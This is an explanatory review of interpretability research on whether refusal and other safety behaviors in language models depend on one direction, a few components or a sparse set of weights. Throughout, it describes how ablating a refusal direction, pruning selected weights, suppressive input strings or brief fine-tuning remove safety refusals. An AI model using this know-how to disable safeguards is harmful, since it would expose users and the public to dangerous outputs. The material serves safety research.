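# Whether Safety-Relevant Behaviors Are Concentrated or Diffuse in Language Models, and What That Means for Editing Them

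## What it means for a behavior to be concentrated in a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Everything it does, from naming a capital city to refusing to explain how to build a bomb, comes from the same few billion numbers (trillions in the largest models). Nobody assigns jobs to particular parts of the network. Training adjusts all the numbers together, and researchers find out afterwards which parts a behavior depends on, mostly by measuring activity in the network and damaging parts of it. Any method that identifies these parts is a form of localization. A behavior is concentrated if it depends on a small part of the model, and diffuse if it depends on many parts, none of which is decisive alone.

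The distinction matters for safety because people want to change some behaviors and leave the rest alone. A developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens (unlearning), change its answer about one fact (model editing), or make it flatter users less. Someone who has downloaded a model may want to remove its refusals. Whether a behavior is concentrated depends on what the "small part" is a small part *of*, and different choices give different answers for the same behavior in the same model. Until that choice is specified, the natural assumption that concentrated behaviors are easy to change in these ways and diffuse ones hard has no definite content.

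### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this as

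x_(i+1) = x_i + c_i

where x_i is the vector that enters layer i and c_i is that layer's contribution. The running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Since the layers only ever add, one can take the final sum apart again and ask how much each layer put in. Most of the methods below lean on that fact.

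Each layer's contribution comes from its attention heads and its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at the last word of a question can encode what the question was about. The MLP transforms one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds that number times a fixed vector back to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

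Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what its heads and neurons compute. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. Researchers can change activations without changing any weights, so the question of where a behavior is located can be about either.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. A common way to find one is to run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with harmful and harmless instructions. A direction need not line up with any head or neuron; many of them can each write a little along it. Sparse autoencoder features are directions too, but here a separate network learns a large dictionary of them without anyone naming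 the properties first. It rewrites a contribution c as

c = e + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + β_k v_k

where the v's are feature directions, the β's measure how active each one is, k is small (usually under 500), and e is whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

### Four senses of "concentrated"

The word has at least four meanings in this literature:

- Few weights. Changing a small share of the individual numbers removes the behavior, wherever in the model those numbers sit.
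- Few components. A handful of attention heads or neurons carry it.
- Few layers. The work happens in a narrow band of the stack, though perhaps across everything in that band.
- Few directions. The behavior depends on how far the residual stream extends along one line, or a few.

Even when an intervention targets a single direction in a model's activations, the equivalent weight edit can span the whole model. Arditi and colleagues show that deleting a direction from the activations is equivalent to editing the weights, but the edit has to change every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the embeddings and the output matrices of each attention and MLP layer.

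People also confuse concentration with three other properties. A behavior is separable if removing it does little harm to other abilities. It is redundant if several parts of the model carry it and each could sustain it alone. It is uniquely located if only one small set of parts accounts for it, so that two competent searches would find the same set. A concentrated behavior may have none of these properties. For example, it might depend on twelve neurons that also do half the model's arithmetic, in which case nobody could remove it without harming that ability.

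### Removing a direction, adding a direction

Two formulas recur throughout work on this subject. Let x be the residual stream at some position and r a direction of unit length. The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r. Ablation of the direction subtracts exactly that much:

x' = x − (x·r)r

If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then x·r is 3 and x' is (0, 4). Everything at right angles to r survives untouched. Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction instead:

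x' = x + αr

If ablating r stops the behavior, r is necessary for it, at least in that model on those prompts. If adding r produces the behavior where it would not otherwise occur, r is sufficient. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests for refusal, ablating r at every layer and position but adding it at only one layer.

A behavior can be concentrated in one sense but not in another. Suppose, for example, that ten attention heads each write 0.4 along r when a request is harmful, and the model refuses whenever the total along r exceeds 2.

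| Intervention | Total along r | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | Yes |
| Remove any one head | 3.6 | Yes |
| Remove any three heads | 2.8 | Yes |
| Remove any five heads | 2.0 | No |
| Ablate the direction r | 0 | No |
| Steer a harmless request (total 0) with α = 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

Refusal here is concentrated in direction but diffuse in components, because the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, while no single head is either. A researcher who removes heads one at a time will find that none of them matters individually, even though the ten together do. A researcher who starts from head 1 and keeps removing heads until refusal stops will conclude that heads 1 to 5 are the refusal heads, while one who starts from head 10 will conclude that they are heads 6 to 10. Both experiments are sound, but they identify sets with no heads in common because the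 behavior is redundant and not uniquely located.

The example does not show whether refusal is separable from other behaviors. If the model also used r to set a formal tone, ablating r would remove that tone along with the refusals, and the table would not show the change. Detecting it would require measuring tone as well.

### What each method can show

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. If the toy model had a second direction that also tracked harmfulness but that no later layer used, a probe would easily find it, but ablating it would not change the model's output.

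Ablating a head, layer, or direction does test whether the model uses it. A positive result is fairly strong evidence that the part was necessary under the test conditions. A negative result is much weaker evidence, as the first three rows after "None" should suggest to anyone who looked only at heads. Researchers may replace the part's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation), and the results can differ. Causal tracing, the method behind much work on factual recall, reverses the test. It corrupts the input, then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

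Pruning tests whether chosen weights are necessary for a behavior by setting them to zero. Because the change applies to every later input, a researcher can also test separability by running the pruned model on a range of ordinary tasks. Steering tests sufficiency, but the usual worry is that a strong enough intervention may produce the behavior through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

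Any claim that a small part of a model carries a behavior needs a control, such as a random direction, an equal number of random weights, or an untrained network. Without one, we can't tell how much of the result the method would have produced even if there were nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Their title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard statistics found brain regions in a dead salmon that predicted emotions in photographs.

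### Self-repair

In the toy example, removing three heads did not affect the other seven, which each still wrote 0.4. In real models, when a researcher ablates one part, later parts often change what they do and make up some of the loss, which is called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) unexpectedly found the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the rest of the model run. One would expect the total effect to be at least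 as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer this way removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that relied on it.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer had directly contributed. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, where this compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

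*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later found the same effect, though less consistently, when it ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. It defines self-repair as the expected drop in the logit minus the actual drop. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

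Some self-repair involves no later head or neuron. Before the final matrix, a transformer rescales the residual stream by dividing by its overall size. Removing a head that pointed the same way as the rest of the stream shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Even a small increase can matter. If the correct answer has a remaining logit of 15 and rescaling raises it by 2 percent, it gains 0.3, which offsets most of the loss of a head worth 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to rescaling alone.

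Self-repair and redundancy both hide the importance of a part, but in different ways. In the original toy example, redundancy kept refusal above the threshold after the loss of three heads. Suppose the seven surviving heads now respond to that loss by writing 0.5 each, for a total of 3.5. The measured loss is then 0.5, although the three heads had been supplying 1.2, so self-repair makes them look less than half as important as they were. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a weak ablation result does not show a part to be unimportant, and they add that more important parts are, if anything, more likely to withstand ablation.

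Ablating a direction r at every layer largely avoids the problem of later heads compensating for the ablation, because the next layer's ablation removes whatever they write along r. This probably explains some of why experiments on directions tend to look decisive and experiments on individual heads tend not to, though part of the difference is real concentration.

Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. Patrawala and colleagues compared the outputs of neighboring layers in seven families of open models. In five, each layer tends to partly reverse the output of the one before it, especially in the first two-thirds of the stack. The cosine similarity of adjacent contributions (1 for vectors pointing the same way, −1 for opposite) averages about −0.2, where one might have expected zero or slightly above. The reversal also grows and shrinks with the preceding layer's output.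 So a part's direct effect can overstate how much of its output lasts, just as ablation can understate how much the part matters. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is also why steering often requires large values of α.

### Superposition, and whether a neuron carries one concept

Saying that a behavior is concentrated in a few components assumes that components are sensible units to count. Researchers have disputed this for neurons for years, and the dispute intensified again in the autumn of 2026.

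The doubt began with neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard example, repeated in Anthropic's (2023) case for looking beyond single neurons, is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. A network that tolerates a little interference can therefore store many more concepts than it has dimensions or neurons, with each neuron helping to represent many of them.

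If that is right, the number of neurons involved is a poor measure of how concentrated a behavior is. A concept that lies along one direction may involve a thousand neurons, so it will look diffuse to anyone who inspects neurons without knowing the direction. Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers hoped to use them to find these directions.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence, some of which he had helped produce. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In the best-known circuit offered as a case of superposition, a car concept spreads into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons can recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neurons do. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (each neuron counted twice, once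 for positive and once for negative activation) had one main job, another 7 percent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. On this account, much of what looks like a mix of unrelated jobs developed from a single original one. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

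Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. This caveat is serious because, with a loose enough definition of "related", nearly any neuron counts as having one job.

Weaker versions of the claim have firmer support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that most neurons in one Qwen model have a single dominant role, but that some mix unrelated roles.

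In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focus on what a neuron adds when it fires rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about password-cracking software and the Gospels. It adds the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, even though the inputs look unrelated. Judged by what it added, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

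In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position that seems the most natural one. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If so, it is reasonable to count both directions in the stream and neurons in the MLP layers, and the two counts need not match.

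None of this implies that a given *behavior* depends on few neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that they could silence the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in their model's expert neurons on each pass and raise its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grow, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Those figures cover everything the model needs to predict a token, so they don't measure how many neurons refusal or any single fact requires. They do show that the neurons a model needs can be sparse as a percentage and still be very numerous.

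Shone and Dunlap report that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which suggests that the fact was diffuse. Yet the individual neurons were interpretable, and most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

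## Refusal: one direction or several

Refusal is the best-known candidate for a concentrated behavior. Developers train chat models to refuse many kinds of requests, including those for malware and defamatory articles. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depended on one direction in the residual stream in each of 13 open chat models. Most later work on refusal builds on that result or disputes it.

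### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the few fixed tokens between the instruction and the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction. A model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one, r, that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other output little. Because they chose r for its effect on refusal, the tests on fresh instructions matter most.

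The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating r sharply reduced the refusals, and a separate safety classifier rated many of the new answers as harmful. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, and its response gave the reason that yoga could be dangerous.

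The ablation had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by 1.5 points or less. But scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that these questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so many of them resemble questions a model might refuse.

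The finding that r is necessary for refusal also had an exception. On a standard benchmark, the Llama 2 models ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) containing explicit safety guidelines. After ablation, they gave harmful answers to only 4 to 23 percent of requests, compared with 78 to 84 percent for the Qwen models. Much of that resistance depended on the system prompt, which suggests that a model can refuse through some mechanism other than r.

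Arditi and colleagues also studied which components write along r, but only in the smallest Qwen model. They examined the eight attention heads that contributed most as the model processed a request with a nonsense string that defeats refusal. The heads' attention shifted from the request to the string, and their output along r dropped. As in the toy example of ten heads, several components write along one direction.

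"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes itself as more an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction, r, and says that r might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Later findings justified both caveats.

### Cones of directions

Subtracting averages finds the direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ, but another direction may control refusal better. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for a direction that controls refusal. They froze the model's weights and adjusted only r by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. The search penalized r if the model still refused harmful requests after r was ablated, if it still answered harmless requests after r was added, or if ablating r changed its answers to harmless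 requests.

The learned directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones, sometimes better, and did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the learned one lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the learned directions reduced the loss by about 40 percent. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore came from an imprecise direction, and refusal is more separable than it appeared from their measurements.

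Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of working directions. A cone, in their sense, is the set of all directions

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal, including all the mixtures. To check, they drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the worst directions in a cone worked less and less well as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

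A cone is weaker evidence for several mechanisms than it may seem, because a model with only one mechanism can also produce a cone. The toy model from the previous section refuses whenever the total along r exceeds 2. Suppose a harmful request produces a total of 4, and b₁ and b₂ are at right angles to each other and each at 45 degrees to r. Ablating b₁, b₂ or any direction between them removes at least half the total, so the model stops refusing. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though only the total along r determines whether the model refuses. This explanation works less well for cones with more dimensions. If r is an equal mixture of five such directions, ablating one of them leaves 3.2 and the model still refuses. A five-dimensional cone would require either a total only slightly above the threshold or some additional structure.

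Wollschläger and colleagues were similarly concerned that ablating one direction could affect another orthogonal to it. Orthogonal directions do not interfere within one layer, but a later layer may use one to compute the other. The researchers found a refusal direction orthogonal to the averaged one, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions λ and μ satisfy it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer.

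Even under this condition, they found several directions whose ablation removed refusals clearly more often than ablating random directions did, though each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the averaged direction. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers did not produce this improvement. They also found input text that suppressed one of the independent directions and got past refusal 36 percent of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did, so the direction is not just an artifact of editing the activations.

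This is good evidence that several partly separate signals contribute to refusal. It doesn't show that there are several complete refusal mechanisms, because the signals may still combine into one decision later in the computation. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction toward the same target answers, generated with the averaged direction, which may have limited how much the directions could differ.

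Even if many directions work, using several at once apparently gives little more control over safety refusals than using one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, used three statistical methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions from Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction worked nearly as well as five. Different methods also produced distinct directions with comparable effects, as we would expect if the working directions form a region.

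### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when a user asks for something the model cannot do, asks an incomplete question, or instructs the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested the last case by telling their two models to refuse everything and then asking harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Ablating the safety directions had little effect on these refusals. They then extracted new directions by contrasting refusals with helpful replies. Ablating even five of these was ineffective in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent.

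That result may partly explain why the Llama 2 models with safety instructions resisted ablation. However, the safety directions came from contrasts between prompts and the others from contrasts between replies, so some of the gap could be due to the extraction method.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern things the model cannot do or be (including requests that treat it as a person), two concern incomplete or unanswerable questions, and one covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

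In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly parallel (0.92), while those for harmless-but-alarming requests and incomplete requests were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling noise does not explain these differences, since directions from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95.

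Steering suggests that the categories do not each have their own mechanism. Joad and colleagues steered along each category's direction with increasing strength and measured how often the models refused harmful and harmless requests. The two rates rose together, whichever direction they used. In Gemma, for example, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 100 percent of the harmful requests and 66 percent of the harmless ones. The crime direction gave 98 and 66 percent at half the strength. The directions differ in how strongly they must be applied, but a given rate of refusing harmful requests comes with about the same rate of refusing harmless ones along either.

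The paper's main comparison exaggerates the similarity because it uses such strong steering that most directions push both rates close to 100 percent. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests is a clear exception, leaving both rates roughly unchanged.

The wording of the refusals varied more. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for unsupported requests made the model say it had no body, while steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it say the question made no sense. In Gemma, every sampled refusal along the "treats the model as a person" direction cited the model's own limitations. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

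Ablation separated the categories better. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction and measured the share of the 47 requests in each category that the models still refused. The table shows the results for seven of the categories.

| Category of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Help with crimes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Other safety concerns (CoCoNot benchmark) | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
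| Treats the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Unanswerable | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Joad and colleagues summarize the last four rows as roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though the full range is 0.11 to 0.49. The Gemma column is the most informative because Gemma had originally refused all of these requests. Removing the safety direction eliminated more than half, but not all, of its non-safety refusals. Joad and colleagues did not select the requests by what Llama and Qwen had refused, so those columns show only the refusals that remained. Non-safety refusals evidently overlap with safety refusals only in part. However, Llama's score of 0.43 in a safety category suggests that the division between the two kinds may not be clean.

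Joad and colleagues also ablated each category's own direction and tested the effect on requests from all categories. In Gemma, ten of the eleven directions removed fewer than 5 percent of the refusals. But the results depend heavily on the choice of example prompts, which weakens them as evidence for many mechanisms. Of two Gemma directions built from the same source dataset, one removed 2 percent of the refusals and the other removed 76 percent. So when ablating a direction removes few refusals, the direction may be a bad estimate.

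### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoder features to reconcile the steering results with the geometry. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Steering along the average of a category's top ten features reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

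The rankings overlapped heavily. In Gemma, any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features (out of 16,384), depending on the pair and the layer. Only 1 to 106 features appeared on one category's list and no other. Joad and colleagues also report that nearly 900 features appear on all 11 lists. That can't be right if some pairs share only 731, but the overlap is large either way. They call the shared features a core and the rest a tail. Tail features correspond to particular styles or subjects, such as terse expressions of confusion, or legal disclaimers in answers to people seeking professional advice.

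A small calculation shows how such an arrangement could produce both of the main findings. Write the directions for two categories as

r_A = c + t_A and r_B = c + t_B

where c is the core and the t's are the tails. Suppose all three parts have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine similarity of r_A and r_B is then 1/2, inside the range that Joad and colleagues call typical, and steering along either one adds the same amount of c. If c determines whether the model refuses and the tails mostly determine how, the directions will look quite different and act much alike.

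The overlap is probably somewhat inflated. Most categories were compared against the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that happens to be weakly active on that pool is more likely to appear on all of their lists. Joad and colleagues also measured the features at the last token before the reply, when the model may be about to refuse for any reason. They acknowledge that features at earlier positions might reveal more about what the model detected in the request.

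The tail may also affect whether a model refuses, not only how it words the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, ablating the features aligned with one category of refusal selectively reduced refusals in that category.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model that refuses a dangerous request has at least detected the danger and produced a refusal. Arditi and colleagues could not say which of these their direction represented. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and showed by intervention that the two are separable, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026). Some jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's refusals) suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request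 as harmful.

This would resolve an older disagreement. Arditi and colleagues found that their nonsense string strongly suppressed r, but Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that such strings hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness. These findings can both be right if the two groups measured different stages of the process. Joad and colleagues cite two more studies that make a similar division. Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into harm detection and refusal execution, and Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

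If this is right, refusal may be much more concentrated at the end of the process than at the beginning. A model could recognize malware, harassment and fraud in quite different ways, and r would only have to represent the common result. The model may also still recognize harmful requests after it stops refusing them, in which case a monitor that reads the harmfulness direction could flag a request that the model goes on to answer.

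### Other languages, speech and reasoning

Harm recognition and refusal also seem to be separate across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Ablating the English refusal direction increased harmful answers in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

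Models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2 percent of harmful requests in English, 29 percent in Korean and 83 percent in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts form more distinct clusters in English than in the four other languages they compared. A model can thus have the same refusal direction in every language and still fail to refuse, because harmful requests in some languages do not move the activations far enough along that direction.

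Yoruba was an outlier in these experiments, and the only language for which very little training text exists. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 25 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. High starting rates leave little room for an increase, so Ivanova computed how much of the remaining room each ablation used:

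Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A value of 1 means that the ablation removed every remaining refusal. The Belarusian direction worked well on most targets, including English. The Bashkir and Tajik directions failed even on their own languages: the Tajik direction scored 0 on Tajik and the Bashkir direction scored −1.3 on Bashkir, where compliance actually fell. (With so little room, a modest drop produces a large negative score.)

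Adding the English direction did reduce compliance in both languages, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The effect was large, though weaker than in Belarusian. The refusal mechanism therefore seems to be present in these languages, but harmful prompts rarely activate it. If a model hardly ever refuses in Tajik, comparing harmful with harmless prompts in Tajik will reveal little about refusal.

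Audio language models attach a speech encoder to a text model that has already had safety training. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) asked which of the two parts refusal of spoken requests depends on. In five models, they measured the refusal margin, which compares the logits of typical first words of a refusal with those of a compliant answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating a direction just past the middle of the text model lowered the margin by 7.10, while ablating the corresponding direction where the audio enters the text model lowered it by 0.013. A direction fitted on written prompts had 99 percent of the effect of one fitted on speech.

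The effect of 7.10 reflects more than harm, because the harmless prompts followed templates and the harmful ones did not. When Foo and Lee fitted the direction with more natural harmless prompts, the effect shrank to 1.79. That was still far larger than the effect at an early layer, where ablation changed almost nothing even though a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts nearly perfectly.

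A lower margin also did not always change the answer. Roughly similar drops in the margin turned 75 percent of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 10 percent in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher margins. Foo and Lee also ablated only one layer at a time in these tests, so other layers could have compensated through self-repair.

Many current models reason at length before answering, but none of these experiments let a model do so. Hundreds or thousands of tokens may then separate the request from the reply, and the model can move toward or away from refusal during any of them. A direction extracted at the end of the request might therefore predict refusal less reliably. These experiments leave open whether one direction is still enough in such models.

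### What "single direction" still means

The claim that has held up best is that one direction is enough to control refusal. Several groups, using different models and extraction methods, have found that moving the activations along a single direction can turn safety refusals off or on with modest damage to other abilities. For anyone who wants to control refusal in an open chat model, the behavior is therefore very concentrated.

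Many directions can control refusal, and some are partly independent of one another. Refusals that follow an instruction, and some that cite a missing ability, persist after the safety direction is removed. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger claim that only one direction works, or that the direction is the mechanism itself. It is better to describe r as one effective control over a structured mechanism, in which various ways of recognizing a problem feed a largely shared signal to refuse. Steering only along r would reveal that shared signal but not most of the structure around it.

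This description may not hold for larger models, because most of the work on the finer structure used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The concentration also results from current training methods, and developers can train a model so that refusal spreads over more directions. Even where one direction suffices, the signal could come from few weights or many.

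## Whether safety training lives in a fixed set of weights

Knowing which weights refusal depends on matters most for fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further to adapt it to their own task. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only 100 ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6 to 75 percent. If refusals depended on a fixed set of weights, a developer could freeze those weights (hold them constant) and train the rest.

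### The 2024 case for a sparse region

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a set in two Llama 2 chat models. Their main tool was the SNIP score, which estimates how much a single weight w matters for a given kind of response:

I(w) = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the reference response a low probability, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes with w. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, which is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They also tried the Wanda score, which multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the inputs it receives.

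They scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the refusals, but it also lowered average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.375. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and many of the removed weights were evidently needed for understanding requests in general.

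Wei and colleagues therefore took a set difference. They kept the weights in the top q percent for safety and discarded any that were also in the top p percent for general usefulness:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

If each list has 50 weights and 30 are on both, 20 remain. With well-chosen values of p and q, removing less than 3 percent of the weights made the models answer nearly all harmful requests, while average accuracy stayed above 0.5. The researchers got a similar result by removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions from the weight matrices. They concluded that safety-critical regions are sparse and suggested that this might explain why safety training is so easy to undo.

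The damage was worse than the raw scores suggest. A model that falls from 0.58 to 0.5 has lost about two-fifths of its margin over guessing. Any response without a standard refusal phrase also counted as a successful attack, so incoherent text would have counted too. Removing directions provides better evidence that safety is separable, because one such edit left accuracy at 0.58 while the model failed to refuse 71 percent of harmful requests.

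Later experiments with random controls also found small sets of neurons that matter for safety. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from a safety-trained model into an earlier version of the same model recovered over 90 percent of the safety gain. Those neurons were 2.9 to 5.7 percent of the total, and random neurons from the same layers did significantly worse. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that masking selected neurons harmed safety much more than masking random ones. These results show that a small set of neurons can account for much of a model's safety behavior. They don't show whether a second search, with different harmful questions, would find the same set.

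### Do repeated searches find the same weights?

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training lives in a fixed set of weights in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They argue that a meaningful safety region should meet three requirements: changing it should change the model's safety, changing it should not affect other abilities, and different sets of harmful questions should lead to the same region. Earlier work had tested the first two to some extent but not the third.

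They examined four methods, which search for regions made of different units:

- Wei and colleagues' method, with either SNIP or Wanda scores, selects individual weights.
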